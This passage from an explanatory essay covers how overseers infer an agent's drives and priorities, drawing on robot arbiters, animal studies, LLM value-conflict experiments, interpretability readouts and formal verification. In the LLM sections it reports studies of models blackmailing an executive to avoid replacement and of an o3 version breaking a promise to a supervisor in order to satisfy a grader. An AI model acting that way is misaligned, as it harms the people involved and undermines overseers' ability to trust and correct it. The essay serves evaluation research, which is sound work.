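Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Most assume that the agent chooses actions that serve its rewards, with some random error. Modular inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent has several modules, each with its own reward, and that the agent adds up their values. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to people walking through a room.

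In their model, each object contributes

*r* × γ^*d*

to the value of a step, where *r* is the module's reward, γ is its discount factor, and *d* is the distance to the object after the step. Obstacles have negative rewards. The model adds up these contributions for every object, and the probability of a step is proportional to the exponential of its total. The method then searches for the rewards and discount factors that make the observed path most probable.

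Distance matters here as the fixed changes did for the robot. At a distance of 2, a reward of 0.2 with a discount factor of 0.8 contributes 0.128, and so does a reward of 0.512 with a discount factor of 0.5. At a distance of 4, the first contributes 0.082 and the second 0.032. A walker has to pass objects at several distances before anyone can tell a mild, far-sighted interest from a strong, short-sighted one.

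Twenty-five students at the University of Texas at Austin wore virtual-reality headsets and walked through a virtual room measuring 8.5 by 7.3 metres, which contained a curved path, 12 targets and 12 obstacles. The researchers asked them either to follow the path only or to follow it while also avoiding obstacles, collecting targets, or both. Each participant walked through four different layouts under each instruction. The researchers estimated the rewards from three of these walks and predicted the fourth.

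The table shows the average angle, in degrees, between the predicted direction and the direction the participant took. Guessing at random would give about 90.

| Model | Path | Path, obstacles | Path, targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Modules, rewards set by the instruction | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Modules, rewards estimated | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

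Dividing the task into modules cut the error by roughly half or more. Estimating the rewards reduced it much less. The model in the middle row gave every module named in the instruction a reward of the same size and ignored the rest, yet its error was at most 3 degrees larger than that of the model with estimated rewards. Accurate predictions of a path are therefore weak evidence that the estimated priorities are right.

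In a second, more convincing check, the researchers combined the rewards from the two-part tasks to predict the rewards people would show when doing all three.

| | Target | Obstacle | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predicted from the two-part tasks | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Reward estimated from the full task | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

The discount factors matched about as closely. These are averages over 25 people, so individuals may have varied more. Rewards for modules outside the instructions were not stable, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. Still, the match suggests that an inspector can sometimes learn about drives two at a time and then predict what happens when more of them compete.

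Zhang, Zhang and colleagues hand-picked the three modules, which covered the path, targets and obstacles, and the rule for adding them. If a participant had also tried to stay away from the walls, the method would have had to attribute that behaviour to those three modules. It can estimate how strong each drive on an inspector's list is, but it cannot confirm that the list is complete.

### Questionnaires and choices

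An overseer can ask a language model about its values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' answers to a 40-item questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, such as security, power and benevolence. From 12 pairs of opposed values, they produced 1,440 questions, including one about a government that proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o scored, from 1 to 6, how strongly each answer expressed a value.

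The models' priorities changed between the questionnaire and the conflicts. Relative to each model's average, tradition rose by 0.78 points and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 and power by 0.38, and each fell in nine of the ten.

The study's design may explain some of this result. The researchers tested only 12 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten values, so a value could drop because it was paired with strongly preferred ones. The pairings cannot explain the whole result, because tradition and conformity were paired with the same three values and moved in opposite directions. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and scored the answers, although its scores agreed with those of three human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

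The choices were also easy to redirect. The researchers asked models to argue for one side of a conflict, to argue for the other, or to decide without a role. Scores for the value in question followed the expected order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, and the two roles differed by 2.46 points on average. When the researchers told two of the models to follow a single supreme principle, that principle became the top priority in all 20 cases, even when it was power, which had ranked ninth in one model and last in the other.

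These models are meant to follow assigned roles, so their behaviour in a role is weak evidence of their priorities without one. The effect of pressure is stronger evidence, because the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice and warned that delay would cause systemic failure, but did not specify which side to choose. Under this pressure, security gained priority and hedonism lost priority in all ten models. An overseer who had tested the models only in calm situations would have been wrong about how they rank these values in an emergency.

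### Priorities that go round in a circle

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that could record such results. Each point is an instruction or value, and an arrow runs from one to another if the model favours the first when the two conflict. The arrows depend on context. A model might favour creativity over factual accuracy when helping a novelist, and the reverse when helping a researcher. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to measure which side a model favours.

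Tang and colleagues point out that the arrows can form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. An agent with such a cycle can still have a consistent objective, as the voting robot shows. With its original weights and votes, the results for each pair are as follows if staff satisfy the third drive completely.

| Drives still active | Highest total | Whose favourite action |
|---|---|---|
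| Charge and keep clear | Go to charger, 0.444 | Charge |
| Keep clear and deliver | Wait, 0.48 | Keep clear |
| Deliver and charge | Take corridor, 0.40 | Deliver |

In tests that each remove a different drive's votes, charging beats keeping clear, keeping clear beats delivering, and delivering beats charging. The robot follows one fixed rule in every test, taking the action with the highest total, but the cycle appears because the removed votes differ. The cycle rules out a fixed ranking of the drives. It also has no winner, so an inspector can't use the three results to predict what the robot does when all three drives are active.

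*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) cites these graphs, but it estimates a model's priorities from its internal activity instead of from its choices alone.

### How the question changes the answer

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (2024). They gave it conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement. They changed how they presented the conflicts but kept the conflicts themselves the same.

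The researchers began with the shortest possible format, in which the model answers with one letter and they read the probability of each letter. Separate comparisons of goals with goals and harms with harms gave each of 14 goals an importance score and each of 18 harms a severity score. The researchers then tried to predict the model's choices in all 252 combinations of a goal and a harm from a weighted difference between the two scores. The weighted difference explained 56 per cent of the variation in combinations they had held back, compared with 23 per cent for goal scores alone and 30 per cent for harm scores alone.

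The model therefore behaves to a fair extent as if it weighed goals and harms on a single scale. This result is stronger than an ordinary curve fit, because none of the comparisons used to produce the scores set a goal against a harm. But the scores leave 44 per cent of the variation unexplained, so predictions based on them would often be wrong in individual cases.

Jaipersaud and Creager then presented 94 of the conflicts in six more realistic formats.

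| Format | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Story, answer with one letter | 37.5% |
| Story, describe the next action | 47.8% |
| Story, act by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, relevant messages open and harmful option explained | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, messages open but option not explained | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model has to find the messages | 2.8% |

In the last format, 84 per cent of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. The model refused in about 13 per cent, so it took the harmful action in roughly one in six of the runs where it did one or the other. An evaluator who used only this format might wrongly report that the model almost always refuses. A language model classified the outcomes, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 25 of 30 runs.

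Adding a story made harmful choices less likely overall, but the conflicts that were riskiest in the short format mostly stayed the riskiest, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A short test may therefore help an overseer identify the riskiest conflicts, but it cannot show how often the model would act harmfully at work.

### Changing what a model believes

Different motives can produce the same behaviour in every ordinary test. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell these motives apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs in which the grader's rewards conflicted with the developers'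 intentions.

Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and respond to that.

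Changing one belief at a time had not shown which authority a model was trying to please. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain style, and adopted that style because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply. The researchers removed this ambiguity by giving two authorities conflicting preferences. They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It identified the right authority in almost every comparison, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

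They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
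| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. An inspector who tested the late version only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found it more trustworthy than the early version. The gap between the columns measures how much each version's honesty depended on that belief, and it grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one.

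On coding style, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early version did, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

This is the best of these experiments at separating explanations, because the researchers identified a situation in which two motives would lead to different behaviour and then created it. A model might still pursue the grader's approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish these.

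### A test plan

These results suggest which conditions an inspector should vary.

| Vary | Delivery robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | Add a little charge | Change how much of the task is left |
| Cue | Move the charger | Reveal or hide a way to act |
| History | Reach the same state after charging and after delivering | Put the same choice early and late in a long task |
| Pair of drives | Satisfy all the others | Write conflicts between two aims at a time |
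| Presentation | Change the lighting and the person's clothes | Reword the request and change the form of the answer |

History belongs on the list because a latch can make an agent act differently in identical situations. History also matters for language models. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) had agents plan trips under constraints such as a budget. When they extended the task beyond fifty steps or made the agents' tools fail occasionally, the agents met fewer of the constraints. This could reflect a change in priorities, but longer tasks and faulty tools also make the constraints harder to meet, so a tester should check whether the agent could still have complied.

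In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three dilemmas, including one in which an agent detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene without approval. Each dilemma had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each model faced every combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. A tester who used only one wording could have reported either answer as the model's priority, depending on which wording they chose.

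The number of cases to test grows exponentially with the number of drives. If each drive has five levels of deficit, five levels of cue and a latch that is on or off, one drive has 50 possible conditions and *n* drives have 50ⁿ. Testing two drives at a time takes 2,500 cases for each of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Drives | Every combination | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 7,500 |
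| 5 | 312.5 million | 25,000 |
| 10 | About 98 quadrillion | 112,500 |

A simulator that runs 1,000 cases per second would test every combination for three drives in about two minutes. For ten drives, it would need about three million years, but it could test the drives in pairs in under two minutes. Language models need more runs because their answers vary. With five wordings of each case and 100 runs of each wording, testing ten drives in pairs would take about 56 million runs.

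Inspectors can save runs by using binary search to find the cue strength at which the agent's choice changes. Seven runs are enough to find it among 100 levels if the agent always responds the same way to the same conditions and strengthening a cue never makes its drive less likely to win. Libert and colleagues measured whether models' choices moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, and an inspector should run a similar check before relying on binary search.

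Testing drives in pairs can still miss what happens when three interact, as the voting robot's decision to wait showed. Ten drives form 120 groups of three, and testing every condition for every group would take 15 million cases. A simulated robot can be run through them all in a few hours, but an inspector testing a language model would have to take a sample, starting with groups whose pairwise priorities form a cycle.

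Finally, the inspector should estimate the drives and arbiter from some of the cases, then use them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. The test cases should include combinations of drives that are absent from the cases used for estimation, as in the walking experiment. If the predictions fail, the list of drives may be incomplete or the assumed arbiter may be wrong, and the inspector cannot yet safely use the estimated priorities to predict what the agent will do.

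## Reading drives and priorities from inside the agent

Two arbiters can produce the same behaviour in every test and still work differently, so an overseer may want to look inside the agent. A hand-built robot can log which drive has control while it acts. In an animal, researchers have to infer this from a small sample of neurons. In a language model, they can record every internal number, but the numbers are unlabelled, so they have to work out which ones matter.

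### A robot that displays its priorities

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether seeing a robot's priorities helps people understand it. Their small tracked robot searches a pen for people, using a planner based on Bryson's POSH plans. Its six drives, in order of priority, are to sleep, protect its motors, scan ahead while moving, detect people, back away from obstacles, and roam, though the priority of sleep starts very low and rises until the robot sleeps.

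As the planner runs, it sends a record of each step to a screen, where the active drives light up. The code that chooses the action also produces the record, so nobody has to infer which drive is in control.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the display. In the second, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself. Participants in both experiments described what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who did not know which group they were in marked their answers out of 6.

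| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Average score, live robot | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the live robot's aim | 50% | 89% |

The display nearly doubled scores, but people who used it still lost about 40 per cent of the marks. One participant with a science or engineering degree wondered whether the robot was mapping the area so it could throw something into a bucket.

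People's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's doctoral thesis on the same robot, reports that average accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any experiment. When the robot described its own processing aloud, observers became much more confident that they understood it, and Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with the same main title, tested the display on a phone and found that more people said they would trust such a robot at home. A care home that installs a display like this should check whether staff can predict the robot's next action, since asking whether they understand or trust it could mislead.

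### Neurons that predict the next choice

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman and colleagues (2023) gave hungry and thirsty mice hundreds of choices between food and water. Each mouse had its head held still in front of two spouts. One smell meant both spouts were ready, and the mouse's first lick determined which reward it got. Another smell meant there was no reward.

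The mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then switched suddenly, whereas an arbiter that always served the strongest drive would soon have made them alternate. When their needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time. The previous choice also predicted the next one better than the needs did, although the researchers measured need only roughly. They defined thirst as the amount of water the mouse went on to collect before it stopped.

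The researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice and analysed their activity in the second before each smell, when the mouse did not know which smell was coming. About 20 per cent of the neurons, spread across many parts of the brain, carried information about the next choice, and their combined activity predicted it with high accuracy. This activity reflected more than the last reward, because the predictions were about as accurate after unrewarded trials.

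The predictions became less accurate just before a switch, when an overseer would most want them. But this loss of accuracy was also informative, because a switch was more likely when the activity was about midway between its usual food and water patterns.

Richman and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain's state moves around a landscape with a well for each need. Hunger deepens the food well, and thirst deepens the water well. At each time step,

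change in position = −*g* × slope × Δ*t* + *n* × √Δ*t* × random noise

The slope pulls the state towards the bottom of the nearest well, and the noise occasionally pushes it over the ridge into another. The best-fitting values for the mice were about 2.4 for *g* and 2.7 for *n*. With *g* at 2 and *n* at 8, the simulated mouse switches too often, and with *g* at 8 and *n* at 0.5, it gets stuck. So the model can produce both dithering and fixation without any change in the needs.

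To test for cause and effect, the researchers stimulated thirst neurons when no spouts or smells were present. On average, brain activity shifted towards the pattern that usually came before the mice chose water, though some bursts of stimulation had no obvious effect. This is good evidence that thirst influences the brain state, but weaker evidence that the state causes the choice, because the researchers did not change the state directly.

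Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, came closer to tracing causes. In their experiment, fruit flies had to cross an electrified strip to reach food. About 70 per cent of starved flies crossed when they could smell the food. Few fed flies crossed, and starved flies that couldn't smell the food also stayed back.

The researchers traced this to three groups of neurons. The first signals hunger, which makes the second respond more strongly to the smell of food. The second suppresses the third, which drives the fly away from shocks. Silencing the third group made even fed flies approach the food. Silencing the second made starved flies approach less, and activating it made fed flies approach more, but only if they could smell food. Hunger and the smell had to occur together, much as with an arbiter that multiplies deficits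 by cues. Switching neurons on and off gave Bodas and colleagues much stronger evidence of cause than a successful prediction could.

### Value conflicts in language models

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can use a weighted sum of these numbers to predict what the model will do. This prediction is called a readout, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Tong Che and Rui Wu (2026) asked whether readouts for different value conflicts have a common structure.

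The researchers wrote requests that each set two of ten values against each other. For example, one user wants to knock down a wasp nest that night, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. They told the model which value to put first, and tried each request with both orders. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserved each value. The difference between the two scores was the outcome to predict.

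Che and Wu first found the direction that best predicted the outcome for each pair of values. They then extracted what these directions had in common, as one or more shared axes. Finally, they gave each value a loading on those axes, chosen so that the difference between two loadings matched the direction for that pair as closely as possible. The readout for a conflict between values 1 and 2 is

*m* = (λ₁ − λ₂) · *Ah*

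where λ₁ and λ₂ are the loadings, *h* is the list of activations and *A* extracts the shared axes. A larger *m* favours value 1. The main results use a single axis, so each loading is one number, and so is *Ah*.

Suppose harmlessness has a loading of 0.3, privacy 0.2 and helpfulness −0.4, and *Ah* is 2. Harmlessness then has a margin of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 over helpfulness, and privacy has a margin of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 over helpfulness. The formula also gives harmlessness a margin of 0.2 over privacy, even if the researchers have no examples of conflicts between those two.

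To test such predictions, Che and Wu left out one pair at a time. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the readout gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer that favoured value 1 than to one that favoured value 2. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect readout scores 1. The average on the left-out pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models: Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B), Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

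These readouts used activations from the whole answer, and by the end of an answer the text itself usually shows which value won. An overseer would benefit more from predicting the outcome before the model starts writing. For three pairs in the Qwen models, readouts taken that early scored 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that saw only the request and which value came first. Without the priority instruction, the early readouts still scored 0.73 to 0.79, while the text classifier was close to guessing. But the early readouts were trained on labelled examples of the same pairs, so these scores are not evidence that early prediction works for unseen pairs.

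Che and Wu also tried steering Qwen2.5-7B, which means changing its activations while it runs. They held the activity along a direction at a high or a low level. Going from low to high shifted the difference between the two values' scores by an average of 42.8 points for directions built without examples of the pair being tested, 59.0 for directions fitted to that pair, and 3.2 for random directions. All eight pairs moved the intended way, though the effect was small for honesty against wellbeing. The researchers used 40 answers per pair at each level and gave no margins of error.

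### Conflicts that the shared axis misses

The readouts were weaker for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. On a scale from 0 (unrelated to the shared axis) to 1 (identical to it), most directions for pairs involving helpfulness or autonomy scored between 0.33 and 0.65. Directions for pairs of protective values scored between 0 and 0.32.

Che and Wu used data on ten pairs of values to predict the order within six other pairs before collecting data on those six. They correctly predicted that avoiding manipulation would rank above wellbeing in two models, but they got the order wrong for honesty and privacy and for fairness and privacy. Privacy and fairness each appeared in only one of the ten original pairs, so an error in that pair could misplace the value relative to all the others. When they repeatedly resampled the requests, honesty and privacy came out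 in the wrong order 88 per cent of the time in the largest Qwen model. Adding the six new pairs improved this.

Ten values form 45 pairs, and nine well-chosen pairs are enough to connect them all. These failures suggest that an overseer who labels only those nine pairs will get some priorities wrong, because every connection then depends on a single pair.

### A common currency or a single contrast

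A common currency compares strengths that can vary separately. In the delivery robot, for example, danger can rise while the battery and delivery deficits stay the same. Che and Wu's shared axis differs from a common currency because only one number changes from moment to moment. If *Ah* goes from 2 to −2, every margin changes sign, so the ten values can only be in one order or its exact reverse. Che and Wu also adjust the activations separately for each pair, so they cannot directly compare the sizes of margins from different pairs.

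A simpler explanation is that the axis contrasts doing what the user asks with holding back. This would explain why it works best when helpfulness or autonomy is on one side, why adding a second axis hardly improved the predictions, and why steering with the shared axis worked about as well as steering with a separate direction for each pair.

The contrast seems broader than outright refusal. The shared readout clearly outperformed one based on refusals in three of the four models where the researchers could compare them, and in Qwen2.5-7B it kept most of its accuracy after they removed the refusal direction. But a model can hold back without refusing, for instance by telling the user to hire a pest controller, so these checks do not rule out a general contrast between helping and restraint.

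A better test would change how much privacy is at stake and keep the rest of the request the same. If the agent weighs its values on a common scale, this should change privacy's margin over every other value by the same amount. *BACH-V* (2026) reports readouts that respond to particular values. These could measure the strength of each value for this test, but not how much of one value the agent would trade for another.

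Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found another candidate in Qwen3-8B, a direction that tracks whether the model expects its current approach to succeed. Raising activity along this direction made the model less likely to go back and correct itself on maths problems. But raising it on one option in a user's list did not make the model choose that option more often. The direction therefore seems to affect how long the model persists with an approach, not how it ranks its options.

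### Readouts and causes

Suppose the engineers add a lamp to the delivery robot that lights up whenever the keep-clear drive takes control. The lamp predicts perfectly when the robot will back away, but switching it on by hand does not make the robot move. Similarly, a signal read from inside a language model could predict the model's behavior without causing it.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models one rule from the developer and an opposing rule from the user. For example, one rule might require a structured data format and the other ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer only 10 per cent of the time. The best readout predicted which side would win with 97 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, but a classifier given only the identity of the rules and wordings reached 80 per cent.

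The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts. The table counts only answers that made sense.

| Steering | Followed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Direction that best separated the outcomes | 15.6% |
| Average of four directions, one fitted to each conflict | 53.0% |

The three methods each found a direction that predicted the outcome well, with peak accuracies from 81 to 97 per cent, but the directions differed greatly, and the most accurate one had almost no effect. High accuracy therefore does not show that a direction captures the activity the model uses to choose.

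Steering closes only part of this gap. Che and Wu fitted their steering directions separately from their readouts, so the shift of 42.8 points does not show that the activity behind the predictions affects the model's choices. Even when steering works, the model may normally decide in another way. Similarly, staff can push the delivery robot to its charger without learning anything about its charge drive.

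A stronger test would suppress the normal variation along a direction and check whether the model stops following changes in the priority instruction while still giving sensible answers. This would be closer to silencing neurons in the flies. Che and Wu accept that further causal tests are needed to identify the mechanism the model itself uses.

### Combining internal readings with behavioural tests

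A readout can save an inspector work even if it plays no part in causing the agent's behavior. An inspector who can read the delivery robot's latches does not have to bring the robot to each situation by several routes. For a language model, the inspector could use early readouts to find requests where neither value has a clear lead, and test those with more wordings, since a small change in wording is more likely to reverse the outcome there.

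Internal readings are less useful for discovering drives that nobody has thought of. Che and Wu specified the two conflicting values for their readout, so it could not identify a third influence on the answer. To find one, an inspector would have to go back to the model's behaviour and look for a pattern in the choices the readout got wrong.

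## What can be guaranteed

Tests and internal readings cover only the situations somebody has examined. A proof can cover every situation, but only within a model of the agent and its surroundings, and it needs a property that the two together should have. For the delivery robot, the model of the agent has to include the arbiter and any latches. The model of the surroundings includes details such as how fast the battery drains, how far away the charger can be and what residents might do. The property can concern drives, priorities, conduct over time or single actions.

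### Never, eventually and within bounds

A single violation refutes a property that rules something out, such as "the robot never moves faster than 0.3 metres per second within a metre of a person". "The robot eventually delivers every meal" is harder to refute, because a late meal might still arrive. Refuting it requires finding a loop that the robot could repeat forever without delivering the meal.

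*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone that can fly north, south, east or west at each step. The drone can always still reach its goal, because a route exists from every square, but it is not guaranteed to get there, because it could fly north and south forever. A drone that chose its directions at random would almost certainly reach the goal, but a proof that it always does has to cover every sequence of choices, however unlikely. An overseer who hears that "the drone can reach its goal" should therefore ask whether the engineers proved that it eventually will, or only that it always still can.

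"The robot keeps every need within bounds" also rules out certain states, such as a flat battery. But the robot has to act in time to satisfy it, because its needs grow while it stands still. The proof therefore depends on distances and rates.

### How low a need can safely fall

*Flexible latching* (Rohlfshagen and Bryson, 2010) derives a condition of this kind for simulated agents that die if their food or water level reaches zero. The agents live in a square world 600 pixels wide that wraps round at the edges, so no place is more than about 424 pixels away. At 2 pixels per step, the longest trip takes 212 steps. Each level falls by 0.1 per step, so it falls by up to 21.2 units during a trip. If food were the only vital need, an agent that set off for it with at least 21.2 units would never starve on the way.

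With two vital needs, one may have to wait for the other. Suppose an agent has just set off for water when its food level also drops to the trigger level. The walk to the water costs 21.2 units of food. It also costs 21.2 units of water, and drinking restores 1 unit per step, so the agent needs about 21 steps to return to the trigger level. Those steps cost another 2.1 units of food. Finally, the walk from the water to the food costs 21.2 units. The agent is sure to survive only if

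trigger level ≥ 21.2 + 2.1 + 21.2 = 44.5

In general, the trigger level for a need must cover the trip to its own source, plus the time spent travelling and refilling for every other vital need the agent could meet first. A latch raises the required level because the agent drinks for longer while its food level falls. A latch of 100 units adds 100 steps of drinking, which use up 10 units of food.

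Rohlfshagen and Bryson normally set the trigger at 200, well above this minimum. In one experiment, they lowered it to 40, which does not cover the two walks. Without interruptions, no agent died. They then repeated the experiment with interruptions that sent the agents to another source.

| Interruptions | Strict latch | Flexible latch | Flexible latch, urgent needs can interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
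| 1 | 601 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 4,551 | 861 | 417 |
| 3 | 4,551 | 1,143 | 472 |

Rohlfshagen and Bryson present these figures as death rates, but the experiment had only 75 agents. The figures are probably the average number of steps, out of 5,000, that an agent spent dead. The plan in an earlier version of the study supports this reading because it includes an action for staying dead. If this reading is right, agents with a strict latch and two or three interruptions lived for about 450 steps, whereas an agent that never ate or drank would have lasted 400.

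The runs without interruptions show why testing can mislead. The trigger was too low to guarantee survival, but every agent survived because none met the worst case. Someone who tested the design only in those runs would have approved it.

In the worst case, each interruption forces the agent to leave the water and walk to another source. It loses 21.2 units of food on the way, plus 2.1 while it replaces the water it lost. The trigger therefore has to be at least 68 with one such interruption and at least 114 with three. If a designer cannot limit the number of interruptions, they cannot calculate a safe trigger.

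The last column shows an attempted fix that let a vital need interrupt another when it reached a critical level of 20. This reduced the time spent dead with two or three interruptions, but increased it slightly with one. Rohlfshagen and Bryson describe 20 as the minimum required to satisfy a single need, although the longest trip uses 21.2.

The same calculation applies to the delivery robot's battery. If the charger is at most 6 minutes away and finishing a delivery can take 10 minutes, the robot has to start with at least 16 minutes of charge. But if the keep-clear drive outranks the other two, residents can also delay the robot. Unless the engineers can put a limit on that delay, no trigger level guarantees that the robot reaches its charger.

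### Two drives and a fire door

Suppose the corridor has a fire door, and the engineers have proved that the robot goes through the doorway without stopping under either drive, heading east to charge or west to deliver. The doorway is 2 metres deep and the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, so it gets through in 4 seconds in either direction.

Suppose the two drives are almost equally strong and the arbiter switches between them every second. A robot in the middle of the doorway keeps moving half a metre east, then half a metre west, so it never leaves and the fire door cannot close.

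Both proofs are correct, but each assumes that its drive stays in control until the robot is through, and the arbiter breaks that assumption. So an overseer cannot conclude that the whole robot is safe by verifying each drive separately.

The engineers could require each drive to keep control for at least 4 seconds, so that whichever drive takes over has time to get the robot out of the doorway. At worst, the robot is almost through when control switches, and it has to go all the way back. It then spends just under 8 seconds in the doorway, so the guarantee for the whole robot is weaker than the guarantee for either drive alone.

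### Minimum dwell times

Control engineers call this requirement a minimum dwell time. It sets a minimum time before the next switch, whereas a latch holds until the need is satisfied. Dwell times come from the study of switched systems, in which several controllers take turns steering one machine. Even if each controller is stable, meaning that it would bring the machine to its target if it kept control, switching between them at the wrong moments can push the machine further and further from the target.

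Proofs often track a single number that measures how far the machine is from its target. Suppose this number shrinks by 10 per cent per step under every controller, but can triple at a switch because the new controller measures distance differently. After *t* steps, it is at most

3 × 0.9ᵗ

times its value before the switch. That is 1.05 after 10 steps and 0.94 after 11. If every controller keeps control for at least 11 steps, the number is therefore smaller at each switch than at the one before, and the machine settles.

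*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives a minimum time of this form for linear systems whose dynamics are unknown at the start. *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (2026) proves stability for linear systems with hard limits on their states and controls. Linearity, which means that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, is a reasonable approximation for many motors but a poor one for a robot whose drives have thresholds and latches. The minimum time can be hard to calculate for other systems too. *On Dimension-Varying Control Systems* (2026) explains how the energy from a switch dies away while the system stays in one mode, but leaves the calculation of an explicit minimum for future work.

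Like other forms of persistence, dwell times delay urgent drives. With a 4-second dwell time, the robot can travel 2 metres before the keep-clear drive takes over. The engineers can exempt emergency stops from the dwell time, but then the robot can stop in the doorway, and they need another rule to get it out.

For some agents, it is possible to prove that they will act on each of their drives in turn. *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations* (Reverdy and Koditschek, 2017) gives conditions under which a robot with two recurring tasks, each in a different place, settles into a stable cycle of visiting one place and then the other. Once in that cycle, the robot never abandons either task. This is close to what an overseer would want, but the proof covers only a simple case with two drives.

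### Checking a robot with fixed priorities

A model checker can examine an arbiter directly if the arbiter's rules are explicit. Dixon, Webster and colleagues did this in *The fridge door is open* for the Care-O-bot robot butler, which has 31 behaviours, each with a fixed priority from 0 to 90. If several could run, the one with the highest priority gets control. Some behaviours always finish once they start, but others stop if one with a higher priority becomes ready.

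The model had 130,593 reachable states, and each check took between 6 and 13 seconds. The table gives five of the seven properties.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot has not warned the user, it eventually does so | False |
| If the fridge warning has been selected, the robot eventually gives it | True |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False |
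| If the trip to the kitchen has been selected, the robot eventually gets there | False |
| If a fridge warning becomes due during that trip, the robot breaks off the trip, unless its tray is moving | True |

The fridge warning succeeds once it has control because nothing can interrupt it. But it may never get control, since answering the doorbell has a higher priority. The trip to the kitchen can fail even after it starts. The model lets sensors change at any moment, so the doorbell could keep ringing forever. Engineers could assume that the ringing eventually stops and repeat the checks, but they would have to justify that assumption.

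An earlier model of the same robot had produced more reassuring results, but it left out priorities and interruptions and assumed that the doorbell never rang. Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the properties verified in that model when they used the new one. The earlier model had at least 652,573 states, about five times as many as the new one, so a proof over more states does not necessarily cover more of what could happen.

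Modelling the people in the house is a large part of the work. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, improved their model of the people in three stages. The first used a log of what people did in real experiments, the second allowed the logged activities to happen in varying ways, and the third allowed activities to overlap. They verified four properties at each stage.

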